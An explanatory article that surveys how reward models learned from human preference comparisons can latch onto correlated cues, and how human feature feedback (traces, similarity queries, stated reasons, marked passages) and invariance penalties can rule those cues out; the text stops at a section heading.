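# Human feature feedback and automatic invariance criteria for ruling out correlated cues

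## Why can training data leave it open which feature matters?

Reward learning is the part of machine learning that infers a goal from human behaviour. Engineers use it when they cannot write the goal as a formula, such as giving a helpful answer or feeding a patient comfortably. They record what people do, or ask them to choose between outcomes, and use this data to train a *reward model*, a function that scores outcomes by how well they match what people want. A second stage, usually reinforcement learning (trial and error in search of a high score), produces a *policy*, the rule by which the robot or chatbot acts. Errors in the reward model carry over into the policy, and the search tends to magnify them because it favours outcomes with high scores, including undeserved ones.

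The usual training label is a *preference comparison*. A person looks at two outcomes, such as two chatbot answers or two recordings of a robot arm (*trajectories*), and picks one. The label records which one they picked, but not why.

A *feature* is any property of an outcome that a score could depend on. The *intended feature* is the one people care about, such as the size of a box. A *correlated cue*, also called a shortcut, spurious correlation or confounder, is a property that nobody cares about but that is correlated with the intended feature in the training data, such as the box's colour. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo et al., 2024) traces such cues to two origins. Some correlations exist in the world. For example, waterbirds mostly appear in front of water, so a classifier can sort bird photographs by their background. Others come from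 how people collected the data, as when only the waterbird photographs carry a photographer's signature. Which property counts as the cue depends on the purpose. If the task were to recognise habitats, the water would be the intended feature and the bird the cue, even with the same photographs and labels.

A neural network rarely receives size and colour as separate numbers. It computes internal features from pixels or words, which make up its *representation*, and bases its score on them. One of these features may well mix size with colour. An *environment* is a batch of data gathered under one set of conditions, such as one warehouse or one group of annotators, and a cue may be strong in one environment and weak in another. A *shifted test* is a test in which the cue no longer goes along with the intended feature. Researchers need one because they customarily measure accuracy on held-out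 examples from the same source, where the cue still works and a model that relies on it scores well.

### One formula and two boxes

Most reward learning from comparisons rests on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) for the score of outcome A. The probability that a person prefers A to B is the logistic function of the difference in scores:

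$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 0.50, a lead of 2 gives 0.88, and a deficit of 2 gives 0.12. Training searches for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable. This is *ordinary training*, also known as empirical risk minimisation. It minimises average error on the pooled data and has no protection against correlated cues.

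*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who wants a robot arm to pick up a box large enough for toys. Every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, and the annotator always prefers the large red one. Suppose the reward is w₁ × size + w₂ × colour, with the size difference and the colour difference between the boxes each coded as +1. The large red box's reward is then higher by w₁ + w₂. If the colours are swapped, so that a large blue box stands next to a small red one, the difference in favour of the large box becomes w₁ − w₂.

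| Weights (w₁, w₂) | What the reward depends on | Probability of preferring the large box, training colours | The same, colours swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | size | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| (1, 1) | both | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| (0, 2) | colour | 0.88 | 0.12 |

More comparisons of the same kind do not distinguish the three rows of the table. If n annotators all choose the large red box, the probability of the data set is σ(w₁ + w₂)ⁿ, which is the same in all three rows for any n. If some annotators mistakenly choose the small blue box, more data give a more precise estimate of the sum w₁ + w₂ but still do not constrain the difference w₁ − w₂, which the shifted test depends on.

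Comparing a large blue box with a small red one would settle which feature matters. The large blue box is preferred with probability σ(w₁ − w₂), which gives the difference between the weights, and the existing comparisons already give their sum, so one can solve for both. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more general result. If the true reward is a linear function of p features, comparisons among p + 1 well-chosen trajectories can be enough in the best case. Here p is 2, so three boxes would be enough. In practice, real data sets need many more comparisons because nobody knows in advance whether the reward is linear or which comparisons to choose.

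Without such a comparison, incidental details of training determine which row training produces. A common penalty on large weights favours the smallest weights that fit, here (1, 1), which give the large box a probability of 0.5 once the colours swap. If colour instead enters the model on a larger scale, with a difference of 3 where size has 1, the smallest weights that still give the large red box a lead of 2 are 0.2 for size and 0.6 for colour. After the swap, the probability of preferring the large box then drops to 0.17. Steinmann and colleagues describe the same effect in deep networks, where ordinary training tends to settle on whichever feature is easier to learn or less noisy in the data.

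Real cues are seldom perfect, but exceptions such as the occasional large blue box may not stop a model from relying on the cue, even with a great deal of data. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) reports theory to this effect for direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a language model on comparisons through the same logistic formula. It describes two ways that reliance on a cue survives even unlimited data: winners may have more of the cue on average, or the cue may vary together with the intended feature and therefore also predict the winner. Both are properties of the source of the data, so more samples from that source do not remove them. This requires some mismatch between the formula and how people choose. If people chose exactly according to Bradley and Terry's formula, on features that the model can represent, then by the standard theory of logistic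 regression enough exceptions would drive the weight on the cue to zero.

People's choices depend on more than reward, which adds another ambiguity. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models the log-odds of a choice as the reward difference multiplied by the person's attention, plus a default leaning towards one option. An 88% preference, which is a log-odds of about 2, fits a reward difference of 2 with full attention and no default. It fits equally well a reward difference of −1 with full attention and a default of 3 towards the worse option. For any reward function, some set of defaults reproduces the observed choices exactly, so a larger model or more samples cannot recover the reward without further assumptions.

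### Evidence from reward learning

Hwang and colleagues tested the box example in a simulator, with two cubes on a table and labels generated by a program. When the reward model received the size and colour of each cube as numbers, the standard method ranked 98% of pairs correctly on the picking task with the training colours and 54% with the colours swapped. On the pushing task, accuracy barely fell (98.7% after the swap), so the model does not always rely on colour. The fall was much steeper with camera images as input. Accuracy went from 83% to 17% on picking and from 100% to 5% on a pulling task, which means the model ranked the small cube above the large one nearly every time. Extra data helped little. When a model learned picking and placing together, increasing the number of comparisons per task from 200 to 2,000 raised its accuracy on picking with swapped colours only from 57% to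 69%.

In that simulation the experimenters planted the cue. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, had earlier found the same failure in simulated robot tasks with no planted cue. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot arm brings a spoon of food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on the patient's arm. The researchers recorded 324 trajectories from an expert policy with random actions mixed in at rates from 0 to 100%, and used each task's true reward function to label all 52,326 pairs. They then trained one policy on the reward learned from these labels and another on the true reward.

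| Task | Accuracy of the reward model on held-out comparisons | Success rate, policy from learned reward | Success rate, policy from true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.966 | 0.100 | 0.827 |
| Feeding | 0.976 | 0.603 | 0.990 |
| Itch Scratching | 0.928 | 0.013 | 0.970 |

Weak reinforcement learning cannot explain the gap, because the learned reward gave the failing policies higher scores than the successful ones (45.0 against 3.4 in Reacher). The Reacher arm folded up and spun. High angular velocity was weakly correlated with high reward in the training data, and spinning took that velocity far beyond anything in the data. The Feeding error is subtler because it involves a feature that does matter. Most recorded trajectories approached the mouth from the front, where the signed and absolute distances from spoon to mouth shrink together. The reward model used the signed distance,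 and the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

More data of the same kind gave mixed results. As the number of comparisons rose from 780 to 7,140 to 52,326, success in Feeding rose from 0.06 to 0.44 to 0.60, while success in Itch Scratching never exceeded 0.02. In a fourth task, a simulated running animal whose reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, the reward learned from the largest dataset ranked the better policy first, so more data can resolve the ambiguity when the true reward is that simple. Tien and colleagues also added comparisons on the policy's own new behaviour over 50 rounds, and the failure persisted, though they describe this test as preliminary.

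They then varied three conditions separately. The first was *distractor features*, inputs that don't affect the true reward, such as joint angles and angular velocities in Reacher. Performance in Reacher fell almost in proportion to the number of distractors left in the input, and improved drastically when all of them were removed. Removing distractors did not help in Feeding, as expected when the problem is how an intended feature is used.

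The researchers simulated annotators who chose with some randomness, undervalued early events, skipped pairs in which both trajectories were poor, or gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. The policies got much worse, but test accuracy, the usual check, stayed high. For the random and the skipping annotators, test accuracy equalled or exceeded the accuracy with perfect labels. The random annotator mislabelled under 3% of the pairs.

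Partial observation had the largest effect. When the reward model for Feeding received all the information the preferences depended on, the resulting policy succeeded 97% of the time in this experiment. When the researchers removed the food from the reward model's input, success fell to 4%, with the arm bringing the spoon to the mouth but spilling the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so the task was still feasible and the problem was the information missing from the reward model's input.

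Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built small grid-world tasks to study this problem when the learner has only a fixed stock of recorded behaviour. In three of them, the agent walks to a goal square while carrying a glass of water, which ripples as the agent moves and settles when it stops. In recordings where the agent goes straight to the goal and stays there, still water predicts success, but the agent can still the water by stopping anywhere. With 300 comparisons, the standard method's average return in a version with lava on the grid was 8.7 with a standard deviation of 12.8, because some runs learned to reward reaching the goal and others learned to reward still water. In a separate experiment, the standard method failed in 6 of 25 runs, and a method that chose its comparisons to reduce uncertainty about the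 reward failed in 2, which is only weak evidence of an improvement (p = 0.08). More data helped here: the standard method still failed at times with 900 comparisons but became about as consistent as the selective method at 1,500. Obstacles and imperfect policies left some recordings in which still water and being at the goal did not coincide, whereas the box example excludes such recordings by construction.

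A wrong reward does not always lead to wrong behaviour. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained a reward model on a grid where the agent scores by covering a goal block. The model had in effect learned to give reward whenever no goal block was visible, and it gave full reward when the researchers deleted the block. Policies trained on it still did as well as policies trained on the true reward, even on a grid with two goals. The error would cause a failure only if, for example, the grid contained an object that destroys goal blocks.

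The evidence for language models is less controlled because nobody has the true reward to compare with. *Reward Bias Substitution* collects findings that the preferred answers in comparison data tend to be longer and that annotators favor sycophantic answers, which flatter or agree with the user.

Length is an awkward cue because people sometimes want longer answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work in which two methods that weakened the link between length and reward also more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favour the longer answer. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that reward models' scores correlate with the writing styles of particular language models. The average correlation is only about 0.1, but every reward model tested had some with a magnitude between 0.2 and 0.4. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) uses a cleaner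 test, in which the task is to pick the odd one out of five foods. If four of the five are always fruit, for example, a reward model can get every training comparison right by favouring whatever is not a fruit. Reward models trained this way often did no better than chance (0.2) on other food groups.

The information that the comparisons lack can come from a person, through *human feature feedback* about which features matter. One example is a *rationale*, the person's stated reason for a choice. The information can also come from varied environments, if an *environment partition* records which batch each example came from and an *invariance penalty* in training penalizes features whose best use differs between batches. Finally, someone can assert that a transformation, such as repainting the box, is irrelevant to the score. *Data augmentation* then adds altered copies with matching labels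 to the training set.

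## How do people tell a learner which features matter?

People can give feature feedback by teaching a learner a feature it lacks, for example by showing a robot what "too close to the laptop" means. They can also tell the learner that a cue is irrelevant, such as the colour of a box. Teaching a feature does not by itself exclude a cue. If an annotator adds that the size of the box matters, this rules out a reward that depends on colour alone, but not one that weighs size and colour equally. To exclude colour, the learner also needs to know that colour has zero weight.

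Most methods researchers have tested collect information about which features matter. When these methods exclude a cue, they usually rely on an assumption about the features the person left out.

### Feature traces

Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup of coffee over a laptop and a person pushes the arm aside. If the robot's reward is a weighted sum of a few features, none of which concerns the laptop, no choice of weights explains the push. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, designed a robot that detects this situation and asks for *feature traces*. To give a trace, the person moves the arm from a state where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak, without letting the feature increase along the way. In this example, the person places the arm above the laptop and draws it away until the distance feels safe, then repeats this from other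 heights and in other directions.

Each trace is a sequence of states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ. The learner trains a small neural network φ, which assigns a feature value to every state, on two sorts of pairs. Within a trace, an earlier state should have a higher value than a later one (s ≻ s′). Across traces, all starting states should have the same value as each other, and so should all end states (s ∼ s′). With σ the logistic function from Bradley and Terry's formula, the loss is

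$$L = -\sum_{s \succ s'} \log \sigma\big(\phi(s)-\phi(s')\big) \;-\; \frac{1}{2}\sum_{s \sim s'} \log\Big[\sigma\big(\phi(s)-\phi(s')\big)\,\sigma\big(\phi(s')-\phi(s)\big)\Big]$$

The first sum shrinks as values fall more clearly along each trace. Each term of the second sum is smallest, at 0.69, when the two values are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. Without the second sum, the network could use a different scale for each trace, and a state right above the laptop could have a value of 5 in one trace and 1 in another.

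The second sum assumes that people start every trace where the feature is at its maximum (about 1) and end it where the feature is at its minimum (about 0). This is awkward for some features. For example, one tested feature penalises collisions with either of two objects and, to a lesser extent, passing between them, so a useful trace may start halfway up the scale. In such cases the person can rate the start and the end from 0 to 10, and the training adjusts the targets.

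Traces are appealing because each one yields many pairs. The traces in the robot experiments had 39 states on average. A trace of that length contains 39 × 38 / 2 = 741 ordered pairs, so ten give 7,410, plus 90 pairs of equal starts and ends. The ordered pairs overlap heavily and carry far less information than 7,410 separate judgements would, but the person only had to move the arm ten times. Once the network is trained, the learner adds φ to its list of features with a weight of zero, then returns to the original push and updates the weight to account for that push.

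In tests on a real arm with seven joints, an expert taught six features, and the researchers measured the error on 10,000 states from across the arm's reach. For most features, the error fell as the number of traces grew. After ten traces, most of the learned features looked very similar to the true ones, except the feature about the two objects. The researchers then built rewards from known features and one taught feature, and compared them with *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward from demonstrations of the whole task. The rewards built with traces were closer to the true reward at every amount of data, even though a demonstration contained more states (61 on average) than a trace.

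Twelve other people, nearly all of them young men with a technical background, taught features in a simulator by dragging the arm with a cursor. Each practised on one feature and then gave ten traces for each of three more: the distance from the table, from the laptop and from a person. Their features were much closer in quality to the expert's than to those of an untrained network. The remaining gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.096), though with only twelve people that is weak evidence of no gap. Rewards that combined these novices' features with weights set from an expert's corrections beat inverse reinforcement learning from an expert's demonstrations on the real robot.

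The advantage was less clear in a harder setting. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, a follow-up by Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), the robot starts with no features. A person teaches each one with traces, and the robot then learns the weights from demonstrations. This beat learning from demonstrations alone most of the time, but the results were mixed when novices had taught the features. In the 2021 user study, the researchers also told participants which feature to teach, so the study did not show whether people can teach a feature they have only just noticed. Some features, such as comfort, may be too abstract to trace.

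Even with traces, the learned feature itself can depend on correlated cues. As a person draws the arm away from the laptop, the elbow angle also changes, so a network that relies on the elbow can order every pair in that trace correctly. The researchers saw this problem when they initially gave the network 36 numbers for the positions of the joints and objects and the orientation of the hand. The network learned two features, the distance from a person and the distance from a laptop in a new place, much worse from these numbers than from positions alone. A fuller description of the state with 97 numbers, many of them redundant, also led the network to pick up correlations that did not generalise. For the feature about the two objects, cutting the input from 27 numbers to nine let the network learn the detail it had missed.

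In each of these cases the remedy was to remove inputs, but the traces did not show which ones to remove. The researchers wrote a procedure that trains one network on positions and another on orientations, then keeps the one that orders held-out traces better. It chose correctly about 85% of the time. Traces that start from many heights and directions would also help, because they weaken the link between elbow and distance.

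The rest of the design gives some protection because the final reward is a weighted sum of named features. A cue can affect the reward only if it contaminates one of those features or is itself one of them. In an ordinary reward model that reads the raw state directly, any cue in the state could affect the reward.

### Similarity queries

To give a trace, a person must know the feature well enough to demonstrate it. *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tries to avoid this requirement by having the person watch three robot trajectories and pick the two most alike, without naming any feature. The method assumes that people will call two trajectories similar if the trajectories match on everything that matters to the person, even when the movements look different.

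The answers train a representation φ, here a list of numbers for each trajectory. Write d(A, B) = ‖φ(A) − φ(B)‖² for the squared distance between two trajectories in this representation. If the person pairs P₁ with P₂ and leaves out N, the loss is

$$L = \max\big(d(P_1,P_2) - d(P_1,N) + \alpha,\,0\big) + \max\big(d(P_1,P_2) - d(P_2,N) + \alpha,\,0\big)$$

The loss is zero when the paired trajectories are closer to each other than either is to the third, by at least a margin α. A reward model then learns from ordinary preference comparisons, with φ as its input instead of the raw trajectory.

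Suppose a representation stores size multiplied by a and colour multiplied by b, with each difference coded as 1. Someone sees a large red box, a large blue box and a small red box, and pairs the large ones. The squared distance between the large boxes is b². The small red box is a² from the large red one and a² + b² from the large blue one. The loss is zero whenever a² is at least b² + α, so colour must count for less than size but need not disappear. Queries with smaller size differences tighten the bound on b if people still pair the boxes by size. A query that shows two large red boxes and a small blue one gives no information about b, for the same reason that the original comparisons gave none.

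In the simulated tests, a program acted as the annotator and chose the two trajectories that were closest on four true features. One environment was a small grid and the other a simulated arm whose trajectories took 2,037 numbers to describe. The researchers gave each method the same number of answers, from 100 to 1,000, and checked how well a linear model could recover the four true features from the resulting representation. They also trained reward models for 20 simulated preferences on top of each representation. For the arm, the representation learned from 100 similarity answers was no better than a randomly initialised network. With 1,000 answers, it beat all the alternatives on both measures, including representations learned from preference comparisons.

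The randomly initialised network also did better than many of the representations learned from preference comparisons. Bobu and colleagues suggest that those representations had picked up features that merely correlated with the choices, and that this made them worse starting points than an untrained network. If so, a correlated cue learned in one task can make later tasks harder to learn.

Ten people then each gave 100 similarity answers and 100 preference comparisons for a simulated arm, where the two relevant features were its distances from a table and a laptop. A representation trained on the pooled similarity answers predicted these features about twice as well as the random network. It also improved predictions of people's preferences, though by much less than in simulation. The gain was about as large for people whose similarity answers the researchers had left out of the training,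 so one group's answers can be useful for another group.

Before collecting the human results, the researchers described the two features to the participants, which they admit came close to engineering the answers. Some participants also struggled when one pair of trajectories matched in distance from the table and another in distance from the laptop. The answer then depends on which feature matters more to the person, so similarity queries may not be as independent of preferences as intended.

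### Comparisons by feature, and what people leave out

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, worked with outcomes whose features already have names. In their main task, people choose mushrooms that differ in texture, colour, shape, height, weight and smell. Besides asking which of two mushrooms someone prefers, they ask whether the person prefers the colour of the first or the second, then the shape, and so on. The learner gives each feature its own score r_j and adds these up with weights. If L_pair is the ordinary loss on whole-mushroom choices, and L_feat applies the same logistic formula to each feature's score, the training minimises

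$$L = (1-\beta)\,L_{\text{pair}} + \beta\,L_{\text{feat}}$$

where β = 0.5 worked best. The added term teaches the learner which values of a feature the person likes. A feature on which the person has no preference adds nothing to L_feat, so this term does not push the weight on an irrelevant feature towards zero.

In the second half of the method, the person also describes in words which features decided the choice, and the learner assumes that every unmentioned feature was irrelevant. It then makes new comparisons by swapping the values of the unmentioned features between the two outcomes and keeping the label. For example, if someone prefers an outcome with feature values (0, 1) to one with (10, 2) and mentions only the first feature, the learner adds a comparison in which (0, 2) wins over (10, 1).

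In the box example, if an annotator prefers the large red box and mentions only size, the learner adds the missing comparison, in which a large blue box beats a small red one. The total loss on the two comparisons is −log σ(w₁ + w₂) − log σ(w₁ − w₂). The three sets of weights that previously had the same loss now have different losses: 0.25 for size alone (2, 0), 0.82 for both (1, 1) and 2.25 for colour alone (0, 2). For any weight on size, the loss is smallest when the weight on colour is zero.

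With k unmentioned features, one answer can generate up to 2ᵏ − 1 extra comparisons, or 31 if a person mentions one of the six mushroom features. All of them depend on the unmentioned features being irrelevant, so a feature that someone forgot to mention produces false labels. Peng and colleagues limited this risk by swapping only values that occur in the pair being compared. A bolder version would treat unmentioned features as irrelevant everywhere and try all their possible values.

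In simulations with perfect answers, combining both techniques produced an accurate reward with fewer examples than either alone, and ordinary comparisons did worst. The gain was largest when only one of the six features mattered. A second simulation used people's written descriptions of what they wanted in a flight, collected for an earlier study. Peng and colleagues had GPT-4 list which of eight features each description mentioned, and the combined method still beat ordinary comparisons across 20 reward functions.

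The experimenters then recruited 36 people online, twelve for each type of question. One group only compared mushrooms, another also compared them by feature, and the third did both and described the important features in words. Each person answered 30 questions, and the third group's answers led to the most accurate rewards, particularly when few features mattered. But the experimenters had given the participants the reward function and taught them to compute scores from it. The study therefore shows that people can report which features appear in a rule they have just read, but it does not test whether they can identify the features behind their own tastes.

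The swap also requires outcomes whose features can be changed separately. Exchanging the colours of two mushrooms in a table of attributes is trivial, but it is hard to exchange the tone of two essays without changing anything else. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty for text.

### Stated reasons

People can explain in free text which features matter, without a list of features made in advance. ReCouPLe, a method by Hwang and colleagues, takes a comparison and a sentence giving the reason for it, such as "the cube is larger", and uses the sentence to split the reward into two parts.

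A trainable network turns a trajectory into a vector φ. A frozen language model turns the task description into a vector t and the reason into a vector q. The reward is the inner product φᵀt. The method first separates the part of φ that lies along q from the part at right angles to it:

$$\phi_\parallel = \frac{\phi^\top q}{\lVert q \rVert^2}\, q, \qquad \phi_\perp = \phi - \phi_\parallel$$

The reward then splits into a part that the reason explains and a remainder:

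$$r = r_\parallel + r_\perp, \qquad r_\parallel = \phi_\parallel^\top t, \qquad r_\perp = \phi_\perp^\top t$$

Write Δr∥ and Δr⊥ for the preferred trajectory's lead over the other in each part. Training combines three losses.

- The *reason loss*, −log σ(Δr∥), applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the explained part alone, so that this part must predict the choice.
- The *consistency loss* limits the role of the remainder. The equality variant uses (Δr⊥)², which is zero only if both trajectories have the same remainder. The inequality variant uses −log σ(Δr∥ − Δr⊥), which asks only for the explained part to have the larger lead, plus the ordinary loss on the total reward.
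- The *ratio loss*, max(0, |r∥| / (|r∥| + |r⊥| + ε) − ρ), applies when the explained part exceeds a set fraction ρ of the total. It stops the network from putting the whole reward into the direction of the reason. The small constant ε prevents division by zero.

The reason loss teaches the model a feature, and the consistency loss trains it to treat everything else as irrelevant to that choice. When Hwang and colleagues removed the consistency loss, average accuracy with swapped colours fell from 0.87 to 0.73 in the two-task setting. They also tested a simpler method that keeps the ordinary loss and adds a second one, which requires the preferred trajectory to also score higher along the reason. This method adapts Peng and colleagues' comparisons by feature to free text and has no term that limits the influence of everything else. On picking with swapped colours, where the reason was size,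 it reached 0.62, hardly better than the 0.60 of a model that received no reasons.

The table gives accuracy with the colours swapped, averaged over three training runs. The models received 1,000 comparisons per task, with numbers instead of images.

| Reward model | Pick (2 tasks) | Place (2 tasks) | Pick (4 tasks) | Push (4 tasks) | Place (4 tasks) | Pull (4 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
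| One task at a time, no reasons | 0.540 | 0.830 | 0.540 | 0.987 | 0.830 | 0.867 |
| All tasks together, no reasons | 0.600 | 0.820 | 0.707 | 1.000 | 0.840 | 0.907 |
| Extra loss on the reason | 0.620 | 0.800 | 0.700 | 0.980 | 0.807 | 0.913 |
| ReCouPLe, equality variant | 0.820 | 0.940 | 0.773 | 1.000 | 0.880 | 0.860 |
| ReCouPLe, inequality variant | 0.633 | 0.807 | 0.600 | 1.000 | 0.807 | 0.867 |

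The main result is that accuracy on Pick rose from 0.54 to 0.82. The lead over a model that also learns several tasks at once is smaller, at 22 points with two tasks and 7 with four. On Pull, the equality variant did worse than the multi-task model without reasons. The gains were more consistent when the input was camera images. With two tasks, accuracy on Pick rose from 0.17 to 0.71, and with four, both variants reached at least 0.96 on every task.

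The formulas also show why several tasks matter. Nothing in the three losses connects the word "larger" to actual size. The language model is frozen and the trajectory network starts from scratch, so q is a direction in which the network can store whatever predicts the choice. If the larger cube were red in every task, the network could store redness there and satisfy all three losses. In the experiment, the larger cube was red in Pick and Pull and blue in Place and Push. A model without reasons can fit these choices by learning to favour red when the task vector t is that of Pick and blue when it is that of Place. The explained part leaves much less room for this, because it equals (φᵀq)(qᵀt) / ‖q‖², where the task enters only through qᵀt. If that factor is positive in both tasks, φᵀq must be higher for the large cube in both, which colour alone cannot achieve. A network that recognises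 the task from the scene could still use colour. Part of the benefit therefore comes from the variation in colour between tasks, which an invariance penalty also exploits.

If a reason's vector is at right angles to the task's, qᵀt is zero and the explained part is zero for every trajectory, so the learner cannot learn anything from the reason. In the cube tasks, the task and reason sentences both mentioned the larger cube.

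A program, not a person, generated all the reasons. For the cubes it attached the same sentence to every comparison. Replacing that sentence with 16 paraphrases, such as "cube is bigger", did not hurt performance, and accuracy on Pick rose from 0.82 to 0.87. In a second set of simulated tasks, the background colour was the correlated cue. The program knew the components of the true reward, calculated how much each contributed to the preferred trajectory's lead, and picked one at random as the reason, favouring larger contributions, so the reasons varied between comparisons. With the colours swapped, a model without reasons scored 0.23 and 0.11 on two pushing tasks, the inequality variant scored 0.79 and 0.90, and the equality variant scored 0.71 and 0.76. It makes sense that the equality variant scored lower than the inequality variant, since it treats the two trajectories as equal in every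 respect but the stated one, which is rarely true of noisy recordings.

Every reason therefore accurately described the reward that produced the label, which may not be true of reasons people give. Hwang and colleagues list noisy or costly rationales as the main limitation.

### Marked passages in text

For text classification, people can mark the words that justify a label, such as "horrible" in a bad film review. The best evidence on this older form of rationale comes from real annotators. In *Practical Benefits of Feature Feedback Under Distribution Shift*, Katakkar, Yoo and colleagues (2021) used film reviews with marked passages to train BERT and ELECTRA, language models that were standard then but are tiny by present standards. They tested two ways of using the marks. In one, the model learns to label the review and tag the marked words at the same time, which teaches it the relevant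 words but still lets it use the others. In the other, a first stage extracts the words that resemble marked ones and passes only those to the final classifier, so the rest cannot influence it directly.

The table shows ELECTRA's results on two tasks. The first is sentiment analysis, scored by accuracy in per cent, in which the model classifies reviews as positive or negative. The second is *natural language inference*, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. It is scored by F1, a related measure that also has a maximum of 100.

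| Task and test set | Labels only | Labels and tagging | Extracted words only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment: film reviews, same source | 93.2 | 91.8 | 93.1 |
| Sentiment: Amazon reviews | 72.8 | 75.5 | 84.2 |
| Sentiment: Yelp reviews | 79.0 | 84.6 | 94.7 |
| Sentiment: tweets | 67.5 | 72.5 | 66.7 |
| Inference: same source | 96.0 | 95.0 | 85.4 |
| Inference: texts of other genres | 86.5 | 81.9 | 77.1 |

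The marks made no real difference on film reviews from the same source, which is why earlier work had found them disappointing. They helped on other kinds of review, and helped much more when the classifier saw only the extracted words, though extraction gave no gain on tweets. An older linear classifier also improved, from 56% to 75% on Yelp, when its training required the marked words alone to clearly indicate the right label.

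In language inference the marks gave no reliable benefit, and ELECTRA did worse with them. Katakkar and colleagues suggest an explanation based on vocabulary. Annotators marked 21% of the distinct words at least once in the film reviews and 80% in the inference data. A word such as "amazing" suggests a positive review almost anywhere, whereas a word such as "dog" can support inference in one pair of sentences and contradiction in the next. If nearly every word is relevant somewhere, a mark gives little information about which words to ignore. The comparison is imperfect because these percentages also depend on the number and length of the texts.

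The marks may even have introduced a correlated cue. In the inference data, the words that the two sentences shared made up 0.25 of all their words when one followed from the other and 0.16 when they contradicted each other. Among the marked words alone, the figures were 0.30 and 0.09. A model that concentrates on marked words is therefore exposed to a stronger link between overlap and inference than the full text contains, and can misclassify a contradiction that repeats the same words. The evidence isn't settled, since Stacey, Belinkov and Rei used human explanations to guide a model's attention and reported gains in inference, including on texts of other genres. Katakkar and colleagues suspect that the different way of training explains the conflict but did not test this.

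### What the answers cost

The methods require different kinds of human effort. Ten traces were enough for most single features, but the total grows with each feature taught. Similarity queries took hundreds of answers to produce a useful representation for the arm, and the users' pooled answers totaled 1,000. That effort can be shared, because answers from some people helped predict the preferences of others and the same representation can serve many rewards. Comparisons by feature multiply the questions for each pair by the number of features. Stating a reason or marking a passage adds one step to a label the annotator is already giving.

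Not every label needs that step. When Hwang and colleagues kept the reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons (250 of 1,000 per task), accuracy on Pick with swapped colours was 0.783, slightly below the 0.820 with all of them. With 2,000 comparisons per task, all with reasons, accuracy rose to 0.913. For the film reviews, marks on a quarter of the 1,200 training texts raised ELECTRA's accuracy from 72.8% to 79.0% on Amazon reviews and from 79.0% to 84.5% on Yelp. Katakkar and colleagues say in their summary that BERT also gained about 6 points on both sites, but their detailed results show a gain of 7 points on Amazon and none on Yelp (86.8% against 86.9%).

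These figures count answers, but the time each answer takes matters just as much on a limited budget. Peng and colleagues paid participants $16 an hour and recorded how long they took. People who compared mushrooms feature by feature took significantly longer than those who only compared whole mushrooms (p = 0.03), and found it harder to describe their preferences. The group that also described the important features in words did not take significantly longer than the group with plain comparisons (p = 0.41). This is surprising because that group had the most to do. Each group had different people and only twelve of them, so a few fast workers could have produced the result, and it is weak evidence that descriptions add little time.

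Peng and colleagues did not ask people directly which features were irrelevant. They considered the question redundant once people had named the features that mattered, and the list of irrelevant features could be very long.

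## How does an invariance penalty remove a cue that nobody has named?

Human feature feedback requires a person who knows which features matter or which do not, whereas an invariance penalty relies on how the data are divided into environments. Suppose two warehouses collect comparisons between boxes. At both, people usually prefer the larger box, and the preferred box usually happens to be red. If the link between preference and size is equally strong at both warehouses but the link between preference and colour is not, the data give a reason to distrust colour, even if nobody has thought of colour as a cue.

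Researchers normally discard this information by mixing the batches. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The original images came from different writers under different conditions, and the standard version shuffles them so that the training and test sets contain similar mixes of writers. Shuffling makes the test set resemble the training set, but it also hides which regularities hold for every writer.

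### The principle

Arjovsky and colleagues split a model into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. Their principle, *invariant risk minimisation*, is to accept a representation only if one classifier on top of it is the best possible classifier in every environment. Write Rᵉ for the average loss in environment e. The training problem is then

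$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e$$

For the usual losses, the constraint requires that whenever two environments both contain examples with the same feature values, the average label for those values is the same in both. For example, red may be more common at one warehouse than at the other, but it must be equally good evidence of a preference at both.

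Their first example shows why the invariance penalty tends to select causes. A quantity X₁ causes Y, and Y in turn causes X₂. The environments differ in how noisy X₁ and Y are, with a variance of 10 in one and 20 in the other. The best prediction of Y from X₁ alone multiplies X₁ by 1 in both environments, while the best prediction from X₂ alone multiplies X₂ by 0.952 in one and 0.976 in the other. Given both inputs, ordinary training gives X₂ a weight above 0.9 and X₁ a weight below 0.1, because X₂ predicts Y more accurately as long as nothing interferes with it. If something then sets X₂ to an arbitrary value, the prediction can be wrong by any amount, whereas a rule based on X₁ alone still works. In preference data, the person reacts to the outcome, so the intended feature is a cause of the label. The colour of the boxes is connected to the label only through whatever led people to paint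 them that way.

### Two environments and two features

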